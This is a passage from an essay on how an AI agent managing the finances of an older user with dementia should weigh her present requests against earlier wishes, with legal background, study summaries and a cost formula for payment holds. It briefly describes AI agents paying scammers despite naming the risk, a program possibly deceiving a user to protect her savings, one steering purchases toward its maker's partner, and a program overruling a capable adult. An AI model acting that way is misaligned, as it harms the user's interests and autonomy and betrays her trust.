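OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature much like the trusted contact at a brokerage firm. An adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated systems detect that the user may be talking about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the conversation, and if they think there is a serious safety concern, the contact gets a short message. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

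The feature covers only self-harm, so it wouldn't alert Ruth's daughter to the wire transfer. Extending it to money would also make it harder to protect the user's privacy. The current message reveals that self-harm came up but gives no details of the conversation, and a friend needs no more than that to decide to visit. A daughter who learned only that "money came up" wouldn't know whether to call the bank or ignore it.

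Users can remove their trusted contact at any time. This protects someone whose contact turns out to be controlling or dishonest, but it would also let the investigator talk Ruth into removing her daughter.

### A test that includes earlier wishes

None of these experiments gives an AI system a record of what a user wanted while well and then has that user ask for the opposite while impaired. *HorizonBench*, the test of changing preferences, comes closer in one respect because its users change their minds. But it counts the old preference as a wrong answer, which makes sense only if the user had the capacity to give it up.

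A better test would keep the record and the request the same and vary the reason for the change. In one version, Ruth has capacity and prefers the choir to the education fund. In another, she lacks capacity but has asked for the choir every week for months. In a third, she thinks her grandchildren have finished college, and in a fourth, the choir's treasurer has told her that her grandchildren despise her. The system would have to find out which version it was in by asking Ruth questions or checking other evidence. If it paid in all four, or refused in all four, it would be ignoring the differences that matter most.

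The test would also have to last longer than one message. Ruth might forget each correction and repeat her request, and after a week she might be angry and threaten to delete the program. The researchers could count how often the program gave in and how often it followed the instructions in her record, such as calling her daughter before wiring any money. They should also count the harmless requests it blocked and check its replies for lies, because it could protect her savings by deceiving her.

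Wiring the $38,000 without the call would clearly be a failure. The choir decision is harder to grade. If Ruth has lost the ability to run her life but still values singing, Dworkin and Jaworska could disagree about whether a system decided correctly. For that version, the researchers could report what each system did and how consistently it did so, without calling either choice correct.

They would also need believable users. A language model playing Ruth might be too articulate or forget things more neatly than a person with Alzheimer's disease does. People in the early stages of dementia could help write her part and say which of the program's replies they would find insulting.

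## Which request should an AI agent carry out?

Before anyone can grade Ruth's program, someone has to decide what it should do about the wire, the choir and the will. Her human agent can start from the document she used to appoint him, but the program has no such document because the law doesn't let Ruth appoint software.

### Can software hold a power of attorney?

Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that in American law only a person can be a principal or an agent. According to the law firm TSP's *AI and agency law* (2025), English law also treats agency as a relationship between two persons and requires the agent to have the legal capacity to act.

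The rules on powers of attorney are similar. Michigan's version of the model act from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws defines an agent as a "person", and the definition includes anyone to whom the agent delegates authority. So Ruth's agent can use a program as he would a calculator, but he can't hand his position over to it.

Michigan law counts companies as persons, so Ruth could in principle appoint the company that runs the program. England's Mental Capacity Act (*Part 1 Persons who lack capacity*) allows people to appoint only an individual aged 18 or over or, for property, a trust corporation.

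Some American states have passed laws to keep it this way. Idaho, Utah and North Dakota bar government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that Tennessee's legislature passed a similar bill. The sponsor of an Ohio bill told reporters he wanted to stop AI from holding power of attorney or making someone's financial and medical decisions, according to Fox News.

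One reason for caution is that the law controls human agents partly by punishing them. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who spends $150 when the principal allowed $100, and has to pay the other $50 himself. A program has no money to lose, and although the company behind it does, the company also has its own interests. In another example, a program finds the same item at $450 and at $425, and buys the more expensive one because the program's maker has a deal with the seller. The user might never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach his duty of loyalty.

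In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat agency law as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid, which engineers can use when designing a program. They advise against applying the law to software directly. This approach seems right, and it lets developers learn from how human agents behave without pretending the program is one.

### Four rules

The program could carry out any lawful instruction that Ruth gives now. Banks mostly work this way, as the Philipp case showed, and OpenAI's ranking of instructions comes close to it. Many older people would welcome this. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews studies in which older people wanted to keep the final decision, turn off features such as exercise reminders, and switch the whole system off when they liked. A program that follows this rule wouldn't overrule Ruth for her own good, as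 a relative might, but it would also carry out instructions that someone had deceived her into giving.

A second rule is to enforce the wishes Ruth recorded while she was well. Dworkin would defend this for someone who can no longer run her own life, at least where her instruction anticipated the situation. Human agents already follow a similar rule. In England, the Mental Capacity Act makes an attorney's authority subject to any restrictions the principal wrote into the power of attorney. Software is well suited to this sort of rule because it can store her instructions and apply them consistently, even when she objects angrily.

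The program could instead do whatever is best for Ruth as she is today, which was Dresser's standard for patients. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that conversational AI should meet the standard of a *fiduciary*, someone who, like a doctor or lawyer, must put another person's interests ahead of their own. A fiduciary program would refuse some requests, such as those for advice on self-harm, and would disclose its maker's conflicts of interest. Erickson notes that AI systems have no such duty now, and proposes placing it on the companies that build them.

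Erickson takes seriously the worry that such a program would boss people about. It could still tell an adult about vaping and warn him of the risks. How far it should go depends on how severe, likely and immediate the harm is, and on whether it affects anyone else. This is reasonable, but it makes the proposal a weaker defence of the third rule than it first seems, because a lawyer with a capable client mostly advises and then lets the client decide, even if the decision is a mistake.

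Under the fourth rule, the program grants requests that could do little harm and delays those that nobody could undo. During the delay, it checks the facts with Ruth and then calls a trusted contact. If the problem seems to be her capacity, it leaves humans to decide whether she has it. Brokerage firms already combine holds with calls to trusted contacts.

*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) describes a similar design for people living at home. A language model proposes an action, and a separate component with fixed rules permits, defers or denies it. Consequential actions need a human's signed approval, and the software can't carry out some actions at all. The model also can't change the person's consent, care plan or list of contacts.

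The design met the requirements in all 18 scripted test situations, which included a withdrawn consent and a failed service. A model without the memory and controls met them in one. But the scripts came from the same requirements as the design, and no patients took part, so the tests show that the software works as intended, not whether it would help anyone.

The separation is still a good idea for Ruth. In ScamWorld, agents often named a risk and then paid anyway because the user had asked. A fixed rule that holds large payments to new accounts would stop the wire even if the investigator's story persuaded the model.

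### Who should control the program?

In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 healthy older adults and nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and a family caregiver, and showed them storyboards about a "bot". In one, the bot locks the front door when a man who has wandered off before tries to leave. In another, it tells a woman that she has been giving her niece unusually large sums.

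Healthy participants wanted to control the bot themselves. One man said it should do only what he told it. An 80-year-old woman liked the idea that it would be objective, unlike "a son who might be trying to take away your freedom".

Participants with memory problems more often wanted the bot to take an active part and speak up for them when they no longer could. A 70-year-old woman thought her legal paperwork should include the bot, and noted that she would have to arrange this while she was still mentally capable. Caregivers felt responsible for the outcome and tended to want to make the final decision. A 20-year-old who supported his mother was happy to talk things over with a bot but wanted to make his own choice.

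These wishes can conflict. One participant had a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without asking her. The friend was afraid her son would stop loving her if she found another lawyer. The participant thought a bot could object on her behalf, because the family couldn't accuse it of wanting the money. That might work if the friend had set up the bot herself. If her son had chosen it and held the password, it would have little more independence from him than his lawyer did.

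All the participants were reacting to an imaginary bot, and only one of the nine with memory problems had been diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment, which often comes before dementia. So even the people who wanted an advocate were mostly predicting what they would want later, as Margo was when she wrote her directive.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen adults in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to tell a program about their goals and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. The participants then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each, they decided whether they would want resuscitation before seeing what the program recommended for them.

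Participants agreed with 65 of the program's 75 recommendations, or 87%. In nine of those 65 cases, the program had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they changed their minds. The other 56 recommendations, or 75% of the total, matched their first choice. Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies got patients' wishes wrong about a third of the time, so the program may not be much more accurate than a relative, though the tasks were different. The nine reversals are hard to interpret because the program may have helped people recognize what they really wanted, or may have persuaded them to go against it.

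Some participants hoped the program would defend their wishes against their families. One said it might be better than "your own relatives that want you to live no matter what". Another's mother had said she wanted a quiet death, but he panicked in her final hours and told the doctor the wrong thing. Others wanted a doctor or relative to approve the program's decisions, and one thought a decision about life support was too painful to give to a bot.

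This gives some support to the second rule, but less than it appears to. The participants were picturing a conflict with their relatives in which the program would follow the participants' own wishes. Nobody asked them whether it should still follow those wishes if they later became confused and begged for the opposite.

### How long to hold a payment

Delaying a payment is annoying and sometimes expensive, so the program needs some idea of when it is worth it. Let p be the chance that the payment is a scam, q the chance that checking stops the scam, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of delaying a genuine payment. A hold is worthwhile if the loss it can expect to prevent is greater than the trouble it can expect to cause:

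pqL > (1 − p)c

This is equivalent to p > c/(qL + c). For Ruth's wire, L is $38,000. If a needless delay would cost her $200 and checking would stop half of all scams, the threshold is 200/19,200, or about 1%. If one of 100 such payments were a scam, holding them all would save $19,000 on average, nearly covering the $19,800 cost of delaying the other 99.

A stranger who phones Ruth and asks for her savings, claiming to protect them, is far more than 1% likely to be a thief, so the program should certainly hold the wire. It should also add up payments to the same person, because otherwise the caller could avoid the hold by asking for $380 a hundred times.

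An agent needs stronger grounds to refuse a payment than to pause it. Suppose Ruth wants to pay a new builder $38,000 to fix her leaking roof. A permanent refusal would stop every scam, so q would be 1, but if the builder is honest, Ruth would lose the repair. If the repair is worth $38,000 to her, c is $38,000 and the threshold rises to 50%. A 2% chance of a scam therefore justifies telephoning the builder's last customer, but not refusing the payment.

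Each check also changes the estimates. If her daughter has met the builder and seen his work, p may fall below 1%, and the program should pay. If the checks find no evidence either way, another week of the same checks is unlikely to help, and the builder may take another job in the meantime. If q therefore falls to 0.02 and c rises to $2,000, the program would need to be about 72% sure of fraud to justify waiting longer.

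The formula leaves out what it is like to have a program overrule you. An adult with capacity who has heard the evidence and still wants to pay is entitled to do so, even if the program estimates a 99% chance of fraud. Whatever the value of p, the program has the authority to keep refusing Ruth only if a person has found that she lacks capacity.

### Ruth's three requests

The table assumes that nobody has yet assessed Ruth's capacity for any of these decisions.

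| Rule | $38,000 wire | $300 a month to the choir | House to the carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present instructions | Warns her, then sends it | Pays | Contacts whichever lawyer she names |
| Earlier wishes | Calls her daughter first | Refuses and pays the education fund | Does nothing |
| Present well-being | Refuses | Pays | Has little reason to act either way |
| Stages | Holds it and checks | Pays and keeps a running total | Passes the request to an independent lawyer at once |

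The second rule gives Ruth less protection against the wire than one might expect, because her instruction requires only a call to her daughter. A program that followed it literally could leave a voicemail and send the money a minute later. Human agents avoid this because they are legally expected to act on what they can reasonably understand the principal to want, as Riedl and Desai explain. Ruth obviously wanted her daughter to have a chance to object.

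Under the staged rule, the program tells Ruth that it is holding the money and why, helps her ring her bank, and calls her daughter. If Ruth still insists, it passes the matter to her human agent, who can arrange an assessment. If Ruth lacks capacity for this decision, he should refuse, even if she keeps asking. If she has capacity, the program must stop blocking the payment, even if everyone thinks it is a bad idea.

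The program should pay the choir. A mistake could cost Ruth at most $300 before someone notices, and she can stop at any time. If we value the embarrassment of a needless delay at $20 and q is still 0.5, the formula would justify a hold only if the chance of fraud were at least 12%. That seems unlikely, since she has been singing with these people for months.

Ruth may well be able to make this decision with the program's help. Michigan's act counts someone as incapacitated by an impairment only if the impairment persists "even with the use of technological assistance". If Ruth can't say what her monthly income is but the program can show her, and she then understands what she is giving up, the program has supplied the information she lacked. This is close to the role Jaworska thinks an agent should play.

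Her earlier wishes still matter. By the fourth month she will have given $1,200. If she has known the choir for less than a year and her limit covers running totals, the program should call her daughter before sending the payment. It should also tell her human agent if the gifts would leave her granddaughter without enough money for fees. The program can pay the choir $300 while he decides whether a smaller gift would do.

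Ruth's request for a new will shows why "delay whatever can't be undone" is too simple a rule. She can revoke the will as long as she has capacity, but a delay could take away her chance to make it at all. Before delaying anything, the program has to consider what the delay might make impossible. It should send her request to an independent lawyer the same day, with a note of what she said and who was in the room. It shouldn't draft the will or try to talk her out of it.

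The well-being rule and the staged rule give the same answers about the wire and the choir. They give different answers when the person has capacity or the program is wrong about what is good for her. If a healthy 79-year-old wants to spend $38,000 sailing to Greenland, a program following the well-being rule might decide that she would be safer at home, while one following the staged rule would check that the boat exists and then pay.

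### How the stages could go wrong

The trusted contact may be the person taking the money. Greenberg's *Cognitive decline planning can't wait for the holiday table* (2026) reports that financial advisers want clients to name contacts well before any decline, but a contact who was honest when named can become dishonest later. The AI agent should therefore treat the contact's answer as information, never as permission, and should not ask anyone to vouch for a payment to himself.

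The program should also choose a contact who suits the request. Ruth's daughter is a good person to ask about the investigator, but not about the choir or the will, because she has a stake in both. A second contact outside the family would help. If Ruth has nobody else, the program may have to ask her bank or a social worker, who will know her less well.

Eccentric people will have more trouble with the program than conventional ones, because software detects fraud mostly by looking for unusual behavior. If an unimpaired retired bus driver sends $38,000 to a stranger who is restoring a tram in Wales, the payment will look more than 1% likely to be fraud, and the program will hold it. He will lose a couple of days and have to explain about the tram, which is tolerable once. By the fifth hold he will be furious, and the program should count that as harm. If the harm to him from a needless hold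 is valued at $1,000 instead of $200, the threshold for holding a payment rises from a 1% chance of fraud to 5%.

The program must also avoid sharing its guesses about his mental state. It can tell his contact that he wants to send $38,000 to a new account, but not that he seems confused. Leaving a doctor to judge whether he is impaired is only a partial safeguard, because a doctor who receives a list of his six oddest payments, without the hundreds of ordinary ones, will already be partly persuaded that he is.

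All of this requires the program to watch people. One woman with memory problems told Chang and colleagues that a bot could "rat you out" to your children about your driving. But a man in the same group said that if he often made such mistakes, his children needed to know. The program can satisfy both of them by asking early on whom it may tell, and about what.

The program can also monitor less. It needs the amount, the payee and Ruth's past payments to hold the wire, but not her conversations with her sister. The off switch is a harder problem, because older people reasonably want one and the investigator will tell Ruth to use it. The program could stop monitoring as soon as she asks but leave any existing hold in place until a person has reviewed it.

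Finally, an old rule may hold someone to values they no longer have. In Sim's study, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one preference during a single workshop, so Ruth's instructions from years ago probably no longer fit her perfectly. The staged rule reduces this danger because the agent uses most old instructions only to decide when to check, then acts on the result of the check.

But if Ruth's daughter is abroad and doesn't answer for a month, a payment that needed only a phone call to check has in effect been refused. Every hold therefore needs an end date and a named person who has to decide by then. Medda and Gong's design is similar in that it keeps a task open until someone finishes it or accepts responsibility for it.

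While Ruth has capacity, the program can go through her instructions with her once a year and after any important event, such as a death or a new friendship. Once she loses it, her human agent will have to judge whether a rule still makes sense. This is fairly easy for her rule about strangers, because it stops applying to anyone she has known for a year. Her instruction about spare income is harder to judge, because it has no such limit and she wrote it before she had ever heard the choir.
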